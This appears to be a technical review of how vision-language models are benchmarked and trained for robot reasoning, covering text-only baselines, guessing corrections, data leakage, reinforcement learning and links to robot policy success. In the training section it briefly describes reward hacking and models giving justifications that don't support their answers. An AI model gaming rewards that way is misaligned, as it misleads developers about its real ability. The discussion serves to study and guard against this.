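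A robot's planner needs to know the usual steps of a task, but a plan made without the camera would be the same in every kitchen. If the instruction is to put a spoon in a drawer, that plan begins by opening the drawer, which is right in most scenes but wrong if the drawer is already open. RoboBench evidently contains few scenes that require an unusual plan, so its planning score mostly measures knowledge of ordinary plans.

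On completion questions, by contrast, GPT-5.4 scores near chance without images. The percentages fit groups of 80, 367, 600 and 41 questions, which would make the combined score about 52% without images and 65% with them. The blind score is probably near chance because of how Luo and colleagues built the questions. The model receives images from either before or after the subtask, so a question with the same text can have either answer, and knowing how tasks go doesn't help. GPT-5.4 must therefore be using the images when it scores above chance, although it is still wrong on about a third of the questions.

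Next-step questions fall in between. The images added 12.5 points for explicit instructions, 7 for single-arm robots and 4 for tasks that depend on materials, but lowered GPT-5.4's score by about a point on tasks that require world knowledge. The marking makes it easier for a model to score about 40 without images, which seems high given that it can't know what the robot has already done. An answer earns a third of the marks for naming the right object, and the instruction often names it. A model told that the robot is putting an apple on a plate can write "pick up the apple" for any moment of the recording and collect some marks each time. Measuring how well models answer four-option questions without the video would take a separate text-only run, and NVIDIA's 2025 table doesn't include one.

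On perception questions, the images doubled GPT-5.4's score. They mattered most for finding the object that an instruction refers to (18.4 without images, 71.2 with) and identifying the type of robot (25.9 without, 73.3 with). They mattered less for questions about what objects are for, where GPT-5.4 scored 45.6 without images. An object's name, such as "ladle", is often enough to tell what it is for.

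Luo and colleagues present the text-only run as confirmation that language priors, meaning what a model knows from text, are not enough to solve RoboBench. They compare GPT-5.4 without images with the best model that had images, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 67.3 on perception and 85.7 on affordance. Part of that gap is a difference between the two models. But images also raised GPT-5.4's own scores by 29 points on perception and 21 on affordance, so the claim holds for these categories. The comparison doesn't address planning, although the 1,973 whole-plan questions are the largest type in RoboBench, nearly a third of the total. Luo and colleagues also write that the blind model trails on all questions that require evidence from the scene, which is true almost by definition and doesn't show how many questions require such evidence.

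### Driving scenes and a university campus

The text of a question can help a model a lot, even when the designers try to prevent it. *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (Gholami, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of more than 8,600 questions about street scenes filmed by several cameras on a car. It leaves out questions that a model could answer from general knowledge, such as the size of a familiar object. Given only the text, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro still averaged 53.8% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 58.8% when they also saw the images. Chance is 37.5%, so the models achieved about three quarters of their improvement over guessing without the images.

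One cause may be that the question template names the camera that shows each object. If the text places a pedestrian in the front view and asks whether driving forward brings the car closer, a model can answer yes without any picture. This is a guess, because Gholami and colleagues don't report the blind scores by question type, but the models did score highest on questions about the car's own motion.

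A small gap between a model's scores with and without the images can also mean that the model uses the images poorly. People averaged 85.3% on these questions, so the images contain far more information than the two models extracted. Newer models may well show a wider gap on the same questions.

*Lost on Campus* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports blind scores that are mostly close to chance. Its questions are about movement through a 3D reconstruction of a university campus, with 1,000 questions for each of six tasks. The researchers ran Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with and without images and calculated the majority-answer baseline. All figures are percentages.

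| Task | Random guessing | Most common answer | Text only | With images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the movements between views | 16.7 | 46.6 | 44.2 | 82.5 |
| Predict the view after a movement | 25.0 | 27.2 | 26.5 | 55.3 |
| Judge the distance to the goal | 23.3 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 61.7 |
| Choose a view on the way to the goal | 25.0 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 72.2 |
| Find a position on a map | 25.0 | 26.1 | 25.8 | 43.2 |
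| Keep track of an object | 25.0 | 26.0 | 33.0 | 50.0 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model can't solve the questions through language alone, and the last column supports this. But the text-only run is a weaker test for tasks whose options are pictures, such as predicting the view after a movement or choosing a view on the way to the goal. Without the pictures, only the option letters remain, so a score near 25% is inevitable. The text-only score is more informative when the options are in words. For keeping track of an object, it is seven points above the majority-answer baseline, more than sampling error would explain. Each option in that task combines whether the object is still visible with how it moved, and some combinations are probably more natural than others, which might help a model guess.

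The movement task shows why developers need the majority-answer baseline as well as the chance level. There are six possible movements, so guessing scores 16.7%, but one movement, presumably a step forward, is correct for nearly half the questions. Zheng and colleagues found this task the easiest across eight models, with an average of 64.9%, just ahead of choosing a view on the way to the goal, with 63.9%. If the usual correction for guessing uses the majority-answer baseline instead of the chance level, choosing a view comes out ahead. The models get 51% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score on that task and 34% on naming movements.

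### The same questions with and without options

A developer can measure how much the options help by removing them. Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *SPATIALAB*, asked 1,400 questions about spatial relations in photographs twice, once with four options and once as open questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the open answers and agreed with the majority of human markers 88% of the time. Across 25 models, scores were an average of 23 points lower without the options.

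Wasi and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice questions alone can overestimate a model's spatial reasoning. But human scores fell by almost as much when the options were removed, from 87.6% to 64.9%, and people were presumably not relying on letter preferences or the length of options. Without options, a question may not make clear what kind of answer is expected, and a marker may reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Some of the drop also comes from the loss of lucky guesses, which the table shows separately.

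| | With options | With options, corrected for guessing | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.6 | 83.4 | 64.9 |
| InternVL3.5-72B | 54.9 | 39.9 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.3 | 39.1 | 40.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1 | 33.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.2 | 24.3 | 13.4 |

For GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correction for guessing accounts for the whole drop in score when the options are removed. InternVL3.5-72B lost 16 points more than the correction explains, probably because the options had let it recognise many right answers it couldn't produce itself, or eliminate wrong ones. It was level with GPT-5-mini with options but 17.5 points behind without them. A developer choosing a model to write a robot's next instruction would want the free-answer score, because the model won't have four options to choose from in use.

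A low free-answer score on next-step questions is also hard to interpret, because a sensible step can differ from the reference answer. Multiple-choice and free-answer scores on the same clips would be more useful together than either alone, ideally with human scores for both.

### A single frame

A model that passes the text-only check may still use little of the video. For example, it could infer the answer from one frame showing a cup near a sink. Dissanayake and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the video questions in their FoMER benchmark with different amounts of footage. It scored 69.6% with the whole video, 63.0% with eight frames and 51.9% with only the middle frame.

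The drop of nearly 18 points shows that events over time matter, but the model kept most of its score with one still image. The middle frame should be nearly useless for a completion question, because the outcome comes at the end. FoMER doesn't break these figures down by question type. To check whether a model follows a robot's progress, a developer could compare its scores on the last frame and on the whole clip, separately for completion and next-step questions.

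### Marking the explanation as well as the answer

FoMER contains about 1,100 questions from ten kinds of task, including the three abilities that NVIDIA defined. The model must give an answer and a step-by-step explanation, which GPT-4o marks separately. GPT-4o scores the explanation out of ten on each of ten criteria, such as whether it matches a reference explanation, whether its physical causes make sense, and whether it invents or omits steps. The average is the model's reasoning accuracy, which doesn't depend on whether the final answer is correct.

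| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 76.3 | 58.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.3 | 60.6 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 62.9 | 54.5 |

NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1-7B scores less than four points below o4-mini on answers but more than 13 points below it on reasoning. One would expect this from a model that has learned which answers are usually right in NVIDIA's recordings without learning to explain them. On the RoboVQA questions, Cosmos-Reason1-7B had the best answer score of the nine models, 85.2%, but only the fourth-best reasoning score.

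Dissanayake and colleagues argue that the separate marks help to distinguish models that understand a problem but get the final answer wrong from models that guess or exploit patterns. The averages alone can't separate the two. That would take a question-by-question count of right answers with bad explanations, which FoMER's tables don't include.

The BridgeData V2 questions, about small arm movements, also raise doubts about the reasoning scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.3 for reasoning but answered only 29.0% of the questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.4 and answered 32.0% correctly. With four options, that accuracy is barely better than guessing. The explanations may have been sound until the last step, where the model confused left and right. Or the judge may give about 70 to any fluent account of a robot arm near an object, because it compares the text of the explanation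 with a written reference.

The reference explanations are another possible source of bias. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B generated them and people corrected them. Dissanayake and colleagues included the same model among the nine they tested. On RoboVQA it had the highest reasoning score, although five models matched or beat it on answers. Its reasoning score may have been higher because its explanations were similar in style to the references.

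Dissanayake and colleagues checked the judge in two ways. Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen3-32B changed the three reasoning scores in the table by about one point at most. On a sample of 50 questions, volunteers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers 65.0%, while GPT-4o gave them 60.0%. So the scores don't depend much on who gives them. But a model can choose an answer first and then write a plausible justification for it, and no judge who reads only the justification can detect that.

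### One question, two clips

Flipped pairs test directly whether an answer depends on the video. The developer asks the same question with the same options about two clips, chosen so that the correct answer differs, and gives a point only if the model gets both right. A model without access to the video receives the same text twice, so if it answers consistently, it scores zero, even if it knows how such tasks usually go. Always answering "yes" also scores zero, so response bias can't raise the score. Random guessing on yes/no pairs scores 25%.

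RoboBench's completion questions already meet most of this requirement, since they use images from before or after a subtask. Luo and colleagues score each answer separately, but they could score questions about the same subtask together wherever both a before and an after version exist.

For next-step questions, a test developer can cut one recording at two points. If a robot is clearing a table, one clip could end when the gripper has lifted a used tissue, and the other after the tissue has dropped into the bin. Both questions offer the same four steps, but the correct answer is putting the tissue in the bin for the first clip and wiping the table for the second. A model that relies only on option length or the usual order of steps would choose the same answer both times, so it could get at most one question right.

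A recording also supplies a pair for affordance whenever one step makes another possible. For example, a robot can take a bottle out of a fridge only after the door is open.

If no suitable second clip exists, a developer can edit an image instead. Wasi and colleagues report that models often failed to update their answers after such edits, but give no figures. For a pot with and without its lid, a developer may have to film the scene twice.

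## Training models on the same kind of question

Developers use multiple-choice questions to train models as well as to test them, because a program that can mark an answer can also reward it. In mathematics and programming, developers have greatly improved models by letting them attempt many problems and rewarding the right solutions, which software can identify by checking a number or running code. Software can't easily check a sentence about what a robot should do next, but if the sentence is one of four options, the software only has to compare the model's letter with the answer key.

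Training a model on the same kind of question that a test uses gives it practice at exactly what the test measures, which makes a higher score harder to interpret. *Cosmos-Reason1* has the most detailed account of such training, which NVIDIA applied to its 7B model in two stages.

### Fine-tuning on written reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model to produce output similar to the examples it is shown. NVIDIA used about 3.7 million examples. Roughly half are descriptions and plain answers, and the rest include a reasoning trace, a step-by-step argument leading to the answer.

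DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that reads only text, wrote the traces for the robot recordings. A vision-language model first described each clip in words, and DeepSeek-R1 then reasoned to an answer from the description, the task and the question. One published description is of a robot in a supermarket, with grapes in one gripper and an apple above a plastic bag in the other. Software afterwards removed phrases such as "the description" from the traces, so that they read as if the writer had watched the video.

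Such traces teach a model to reason from a complete description, but not to write one. If the description leaves out the lid on a pot, the reasoning will miss it too. This is a weakness because most of the errors that an annotator traced to their source in Guardian, the failure detector, began with a false description of the pictures.

### Reinforcement learning on 30,304 questions

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model receives questions without traces, and its own answers earn the reward. It writes nine answers to each question, and the training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the group:

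advantage = (reward of the answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and three of the nine answers are right. The mean reward is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.4 and each wrong one −0.7. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all nine answers are right, or all nine are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Before Fang and colleagues trained Robix with the same method, they had the model answer each question eight times and dropped any question on which all eight answers got the same reward.

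A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model based it on the video or guessed. A model that guesses blindly among four options is right in about two of nine attempts. The effect of lucky guesses evens out over many questions, but training strengthens any habit that beats guessing, such as following the gripper or preferring a certain kind of option.

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task. To guard against it, NVIDIA had people check the questions for ambiguity and spread the right answers evenly across the options, so that a model couldn't score well by always choosing B. The software also reshuffled the options each time a question came up. Like a circular test, shuffling doesn't remove clues in the content of the options, so a model can still learn to pick options that describe turns in the driving questions.

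NVIDIA also gave the model a format reward for putting its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The accuracy check reads only the text between the answer markers, so it would count a correct answer anywhere else as wrong. The format reward doesn't teach the model anything about robots, but it can raise a test score if the check couldn't read some of the model's earlier answers.

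Neither reward checks that the reasoning supports the answer. In a driving example from before this stage, the model reasoned that it could not move into the left lane because of oncoming traffic, then chose "change to left lane". Fang and colleagues saw the same problem in Robix, which reasoned correctly that a tissue belonged in the bin, then planned to handle a paper cup. They added a penalty for such inconsistencies, judged by a separate language model.

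Although the answers are marked automatically, writing good questions takes human work. Only 1,092 of the 30,304 questions, under 4%, are about embodied reasoning, because a person had to find options that were plausible but clearly wrong. Another 5,133 are human-written questions about physical common sense. Software generated the other 24,079 by, for example, playing a video backwards and asking which way it ran.

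The embodied questions had influence far out of proportion to their number, because NVIDIA sampled each dataset equally often. Training ran for 500 steps of 128 questions, or 64,000 in total. If the nine sources counted as nine datasets, each supplied about 7,100 of these. The model would then have trained on each of the 240 BridgeData V2 questions about 30 times, but on at most 7,100 of the 9,994 questions about the direction of time.

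### Gains by subset

The table shows the percentage of right answers on NVIDIA's embodied reasoning benchmark at each point in the training. The starting model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Subset | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Change in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | 38.0 | 58.8 | 73.5 | +14.7 |
| Driving | 36.0 | 55.6 | 67.0 | +11.4 |
| AgiBot | 40.4 | 49.4 | 54.2 | +4.8 |
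| RoboVQA | 82.5 | 83.8 | 86.8 | +3.0 |
| RoboFail | 57.6 | 60.0 | 62.0 | +2.0 |
| HoloAssist | 50.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 | −3.0 |
| Mean of the six | 50.8 | 61.8 | 67.3 | +5.5 |

*Cosmos-Reason1* reports that reinforcement learning raised the average score by 5.0 points, from 60.7 to 65.7. That average covers six embodied subsets and a common-sense test, whose score rose by only 1.9 points. A summary on NVIDIA's developer site describes the 65.7 as an average over robotics and driving benchmarks, but the six embodied subsets alone average 67.3.

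The 5.5-point gain has a margin of error of about 5.4 points if the two scores are treated as independent. Both scores come from the same questions, so the true margin is probably smaller and the gain is probably real. But BridgeData V2 and driving account for four-fifths of it. With about 100 questions per subset, only the BridgeData V2 gain clearly exceeds its own margin, and the drop on HoloAssist could easily be due to chance.

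### Better reasoning or familiar questions

A model's score on these tests can rise because the model reasons better about physical scenes, has learned how one dataset's annotators divide and name actions, or has become used to the multiple-choice format. A developer can separate these explanations with the following controls.

| Control | What it can rule out | Did NVIDIA run it in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
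| Held-out episodes | Memory of the clip or of what happened next | Yes |
| Held-out tasks | Memory of the usual steps of a particular job | Not reported |
| Held-out dataset | Familiarity with one collection's labels and style | Yes, with RoboFail |
| Changed format | Skill at multiple-choice questions | Not reported |

Reinforcement learning added nearly 15 points on one subset and nothing on another. All six subsets use multiple-choice questions, so greater familiarity with the format should have helped on all of them. Even without a test that changes the format, the results suggest that familiarity isn't the main cause of the gains.

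It is harder to tell whether the gains come from better reasoning or familiarity with the dataset. The BridgeData V2 gain came after training on only 240 questions, while training on 9,994 questions about the direction of time raised the score on that skill by 8.5 points. Repeated training on a few hundred questions seems more likely to teach a model the particulars of one robot set-up than a new understanding of physical scenes.

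The small gain on RoboFail seems to support this, since RoboFail is the only source that NVIDIA kept out of training. Over both stages, the RoboFail score rose by 4.4 points, while scores on the other five sources rose by an average of 19. But RoboFail's questions are about completion and possibility, and the score on RoboVQA, which covers the same topics and was in the training data, rose by only 4.3 points. The large gains are all on sources whose questions are mainly about the next action, and the benchmark has no held-out source of that kind. EgoPlan-Bench could serve as one, and Cosmos-Reason1-7B scored 33.3% on it, about eight points above guessing.

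NVIDIA attributes the flat RoboFail score mainly to a lack of representative training data and expects training on similar examples to raise it significantly. That may well be right, but after such training RoboFail would no longer show how the model handles unfamiliar material.

Fang and colleagues came closest to a changed-format test when they evaluated Cosmos-Reason1-7B on Agibot-ER, their own test built from AgiBot recordings. It scored 38.0%, compared with 48.2% for the model it was fine-tuned from. That 10-point loss is larger than the margin of error of about seven points. On NVIDIA's own AgiBot questions, fine-tuning had raised the score by nine points. Fang and colleagues were promoting a competing model, and they don't say whether the version they tested had been trained with reinforcement learning. Even so, a gain in general reasoning about these recordings should have carried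 over to questions written by someone else.

The same comparison shows that the training may have made the model worse at other tasks. On Where2Place, where a model has to point to a free spot for an object, Cosmos-Reason1-7B scored 11.4 and its starting model scored 33.0. It also did worse on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Some of this may be the format problem in reverse, because a model trained to choose letters may do badly when it has to give coordinates.

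### Leakage between clips, episodes and tasks

Leakage is when information about the test questions gets into the training data, for example through other clips of a test episode. The risk was large with HoloAssist, because NVIDIA cut its 1,758 videos into 139,653 clips, or about 79 per video. The 100 test clips come from 34 of these videos. If NVIDIA had removed only the test clips, about 2,600 other clips from those videos would have stayed in the training set.

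NVIDIA therefore removed all 34 videos. It also kept the AgiBot test episodes out of training and took the RoboVQA and BridgeData V2 test clips from those datasets' official validation splits. For driving, it reports only that the test samples were not in the training set, so the training set may have included other footage from the same drives.

Holding out whole episodes still leaves some overlap. Sermanet and colleagues shared no episodes between RoboVQA's training and test sets, but the same rooms can appear in both. They also found that 23 of the 43 test episodes have a request, such as restocking the tea boxes, that occurs in training. A different person may have carried it out on a different day, but the steps and their usual order are likely to be similar, so a model could answer a next-step question by recalling how the job normally goes. Comparing the model's scores on these 23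 episodes with its scores on the other 20 would show how much such recall helps.

In one test of Robix, Fang and colleagues used 16 everyday tasks from AgiBot, such as making a sandwich, and kept all of them out of the training data. On the 142 planning steps in these tasks, reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's accuracy from 57.8% to 59.6% and the 32B model's from 64.0% to 64.4%, which is no clear gain. It helped more on 225 steps from ByteDance's own unseen scenarios, where accuracy rose by 8.3 points for the 7B model and 3.3 points for the 32B model.

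### The successors in 2026

NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2 is a family of three models. NVIDIA built the largest, released in April 2026, on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B and trained it on the same datasets as Cosmos-Reason1 plus 11 more, including first-person videos, simulated physics, driving and surgery. The Cosmos 3 family followed in June. The paper *Cosmos 3* reports scores for both families and for the Qwen models they started from, on NVIDIA's benchmark and on ERQA, Google DeepMind's test. In each table cell, the starting model's score comes first.

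| Trained model | NVIDIA's benchmark | ERQA |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 32B | 61.3 → 74.9 | 46.5 → 42.8 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 8B | 56.9 → 71.2 | 44.0 → 44.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 2B | 48.9 → 59.0 | 37.8 → 37.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 61.3 → 74.1 | 46.5 → 51.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 56.9 → 69.7 | 44.0 → 46.0 |

The five models gained an average of 12.7 points on NVIDIA's benchmark and 0.5 on ERQA. With 400 questions, ERQA can't reliably detect a gain of less than about seven points, but it would have detected gains as large as those on NVIDIA's benchmark. ERQA uses still images, and its questions are more about space than about progress through a task, so the training may have improved skills that ERQA doesn't measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is about level with the untrained Qwen3-VL-32B on NVIDIA's benchmark, scored 65.2% on ERQA, far above every model in the table.

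Cosmos 3 did somewhat better on ERQA than Cosmos-Reason2. Its training data include a set of robotics questions from the EO-Data-1.5M collection. NVIDIA also calls this set ERQA, and its questions may resemble the test. For the part of Cosmos 3 that answers questions, NVIDIA describes only pre-training and fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning. The Super model still came within a point of Cosmos-Reason2 32B on NVIDIA's benchmark, so reinforcement learning doesn't seem necessary for a high score there.

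NVIDIA also tried to limit the loss of general skills by mixing one part of general pre-training data with four parts of specialised data during fine-tuning. On 19 general tests, Cosmos 3 Super averaged 73.7, just above its starting model's 72.8, while Cosmos-Reason2 32B averaged 70.0.

Two tests from outside NVIDIA found little benefit from its training. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces images with written descriptions, so a model only has to reason about space. Cosmos-Reason2 8B scored 42.1% on its 3,892 questions. The model it was trained from, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored the same when it answered directly and 45.7% when it reasoned first. Guo and colleagues suggest that the training data for specialised models may be too narrow or too dependent on templates, or that the training erases some general knowledge. Cosmos-Reason2 seems to have specialised without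 becoming better in general, like the failure detectors that scored no better than their base models.

*Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a quantity, such as the number of objects or their length, stays the same through a physical transformation. Cosmos Reason was right only 0.3% of the time when the number changed and 4.5% of the time when the length changed. Like the other models, it evidently answered "the same" almost every time, a bias that training on physical reasoning should have weakened.

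Other developers have had more success on outside tests. *MolmoAct2* (2026) reports that Molmo2-ER, a model trained for embodied reasoning, improved by 17% over its base model across 13 established benchmarks, including ERQA. Most of these benchmarks test pointing and spatial relations. The result therefore shows that specialised training can carry over to questions written by other teams, but it doesn't show this for questions about task completion, whether an action is possible, or the next action.

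## Whether higher scores mean better robot behaviour

When one model beats another on questions about robot videos, a developer may conclude that the higher-scoring model would be a better planner or judge for a robot, or that it would be a better starting point for a policy that moves the arm. A planner answers in words, as the model did in the test, but a policy outputs movements, which the developer has to retrain the model to produce. A model could therefore be good for one purpose and not the other.

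Testing either conclusion requires closed-loop evaluation, in which the model's outputs control a real or simulated robot and researchers measure the outcome. Most of the evidence so far is about robot policies and comes from simulators.

### Nine models turned into policies

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, built policies from nine vision-language models in the same way. They gave each model a picture, an instruction and one new learnable input, and trained a small added network to turn the model's response to that input into arm movements. These additions made up less than 1% of each policy's parameters. They then trained the whole model on robot recordings. The policies received one low-resolution camera image and no information about the arm's position, so that they had to rely on what the model could see and read.

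The team tested the policies in three simulators. In Calvin, a robot attempts five tasks in a row in a scene it has not seen, and the score is the average number it completes before failing. For SimplerEnv, the policies learned from real BridgeData V2 recordings and then acted in a simulated copy of that set-up. Libero-10 has ten longer tabletop tasks. SimplerEnv and Libero-10 scores are the percentage of attempts that succeed.

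| Model | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv | Libero-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.94 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.86 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| PaliGemma 1 | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| Kosmos-2 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |

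Kosmos-2, an older and smaller model that is good at locating objects in pictures, comes last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' results on each benchmark with their scores on question-answering tests, and found correlations of 0.84 for Calvin, −0.36 for SimplerEnv and −0.19 for Libero.

The question-answering measure is rough. For the Qwen models, it is the average of 18 tests, including ERQA, that mostly cover general picture and video understanding. PaliGemma's score comes from four tests and Kosmos-2's from one, and the team lowered both scores by an amount it chose to reflect the models' narrower abilities. The robot results are also too close together to be very informative. On Libero, seven of the nine policies scored between 43% and 47%, and with 500 attempts per policy the margin of error is about four points. On SimplerEnv, with only 96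 attempts per policy, it is up to ten points.

Starting from a vision-language model helps a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-VL-3B design from random initial values, its Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 1.38 and its SimplerEnv score from 48% to 16%. It is doubtful whether the model that scores better on questions is the better one to start from.

### The same robots, a different conclusion

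Luo and colleagues concluded, more optimistically, that RoboBench scores predict how well a model will do as a policy. They compared eight models' scores on groups of RoboBench questions with the same models' results on Calvin and Libero. Those robot results match the ones in *VLM4VLA* to the last printed digit, so the two studies share one set of robot experiments, except that Luo and colleagues left out Kosmos-2 and SimplerEnv.

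They give p-values but no intervals for their correlations. The usual way to calculate an interval is to convert the correlation *r* into

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

then add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and convert both ends back. For r = 0.884 and eight models, z is 1.39 and the margin is 0.88, so z runs from 0.52 to 2.27 and r from 0.48 to 0.98. The table applies this to all twelve correlations.

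| RoboBench questions about | r with Calvin | 95% interval | r with Libero | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.88 | 0.48 to 0.98 | 0.01 | −0.70 to 0.71 |
| Scenes | 0.83 | 0.31 to 0.97 | 0.06 | −0.67 to 0.74 |
| The robot and its viewpoint | 0.63 | −0.14 to 0.92 | −0.07 | −0.74 to 0.67 |
| Contact points and paths | 0.05 | −0.68 to 0.73 | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| Base position | 0.08 | −0.66 to 0.74 | −0.68 | −0.94 to 0.05 |
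| Causes of execution errors | −0.06 | −0.73 to 0.67 | −0.26 | −0.81 to 0.55 |

With eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and only two of the twelve do. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 four times out of five would take about 29 models.

The studies are consistent, since both find a clear relation on Calvin and none between general perception and Libero. The relation on Calvin depends mostly on the difference between the PaliGemma and Qwen models. The two PaliGemma models scored 17% and 18% on the object questions, the six Qwen models scored between 41% and 52%, and every Qwen policy beat both PaliGemma policies. Among the six Qwen models alone, the correlation between object scores and Calvin results is about −0.24. A developer could therefore use the object questions to choose Qwen over PaliGemma for this task, but not to choose among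 the Qwen models. The same object scores have a correlation of −0.38 with the SimplerEnv results, so including that simulator would have weakened the claim.

The 0.68 correlation between affordance scores and Libero results is weaker evidence than it looks. The eight models scored between 17% and 28% on questions about contact points and paths, where guessing would score 25%. A developer can't learn much from ranking models when nearly all of them perform at about chance. Scores on questions about base position, which Luo and colleagues also count as affordance, have an equally strong negative correlation with Libero results.

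None of the twelve correlations involves RoboBench's questions about whether a step is complete or which step comes next. Scores on the most similar questions, about the causes of execution errors, show no relation to results in either simulator.

### Teaching a model to answer before teaching it to move

Models differ in many ways, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. A cleaner experiment trains one model on questions about robots and checks whether the policy built from it improves. Zhang and colleagues did this with Robo2VLM, a set of 667,000 questions made from 176,000 real robot recordings. It includes questions about whether the robot succeeded and where it will move next. In one, a robot has to flip the switch on an extension cord, and the model chooses the coloured arrow that shows the robot's next movement.

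Training on Robo2VLM raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on that dataset's own test by 60%. But a robot policy built from the trained model scored 3.76 on Calvin, compared with 3.86 without the extra training. The policy also scored slightly lower, by between 0.01 and 0.18, after each of six other forms of extra training, including pointing, spatial questions and drawing depth maps. Changing only the wording around the instruction lowered one policy's score by 0.11, so these small losses are better evidence that the extra training didn't help than that it did harm.

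Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the vision encoder, the part of a model that turns images into numbers the rest of the model can use. In another experiment, they first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict the arm movements in real BridgeData V2 recordings, then froze the encoder and built a policy. The policy succeeded in 46% of SimplerEnv attempts when the encoder had been trained in the first stage, and in 28% when it had been frozen then too, the same rate as with no first stage. Grasping a cup evidently requires different visual detail from describing it, and a model can learn to answer questions about the cup without learning the detail needed to grasp it.

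*Vlaser* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same gap and one way to narrow it. The researchers trained InternVL3-2B on several million questions about embodied reasoning, including material from RoboVQA and Robo2VLM, and its average over 12 such tests rose from 15.2 to 45.3. They also made a second set of two million questions about the robots and scenes the policies would face. The table gives the success rates of the resulting policies.

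| Closed-loop test | No extra training | General embodied questions | Questions about the same robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm | 41.8 | 43.2 | 65.1 |
| Google robot, familiar visuals | 64.0 | 68.7 | 76.2 |
| Google robot, varied conditions | 54.7 | 51.3 | 59.0 |
| Two-armed robot | 55.8 | 54.5 | 67.5 |

The general questions made little difference to the policies, but the questions about the same robot helped in all four tests. Yang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between internet pictures and a robot's view. However, they generated the same-robot questions in the simulators they used for testing, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with those scenes. Zhang and colleagues also tested a question set made partly from Calvin recordings, and it didn't improve the Calvin policy. The two results are hard to reconcile because the teams used different base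 models, policy designs and simulators.

### Policies that succeed without understanding the task

Question scores can also fail to correlate with robot performance because of the robot test. If a policy can succeed by repeating memorised movements, its success rate is a poor measure of reasoning, so there is no reason to expect question scores to predict it. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces BeTTER, a simulated benchmark designed to detect this. It has ten basic tasks and 60 variations, in which objects move, steps come in a new order or a similar-looking object replaces the target. The variations use movements that the policy has already learned, so failures are unlikely to come from poor motor skill.

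In one task, three leading policies learned to pack a burger and then fries, and to pack a burger and then a drink. They were tested on packing fries and then a drink. Their success rates were 40% to 75% on the familiar orders but 5%, 15% and 0% on the new one, because they tended to reach for the burger first whatever the instruction said. In another variation, packing during training always began with two burgers on the table. When a test began with one burger, the policies skipped it and went straight to the fries, because they had learned that one remaining burger means the first step is done.

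Multiple-choice questions about the next action are designed to catch this mistake. The same policies score about 97% or more on Libero, but so does a policy trained on no robot or question data before Libero. Libero scores that high therefore can't show whether a model's reasoning matters.

The result was different on Calvin, which uses an unfamiliar scene. The BeTTER team's policy completed 3.67 tasks in a row without prior training, 3.86 after training on robot recordings, and 4.09 after training on robot recordings mixed with picture and video questions. This suggests that questions can help when a model learns from them alongside movements. But the 2B model's score on EgoPlan-Bench2 fell from 33.4% to 32.0% after training on the same kind of mixture, so that score would not have predicted the improvement on Calvin.

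The BeTTER paper argues that static questions are still a useful check on whether a policy's underlying model keeps its reasoning ability. When InternVL3.5 was shrunk from 8 billion parameters to 2 billion, a size that fits on a robot, its score on EgoPlan-Bench2 fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. To support this argument fully, the paper would also need to show that models whose scores drop less on the questions fail less often on BeTTER.

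### Evidence about planners

The test question is much more like the job for a model that plans in words. The RoboVQA errands, in which a person corrected a planner's wrong steps, were an early attempt to measure both. Sermanet and colleagues report a cognitive intervention rate, the share of planned steps the person had to replace, and a physical intervention rate, the share of movements a person had to make. They average the two, so a perfect planner paired with a robot steered entirely by hand would have an overall rate of 50%.

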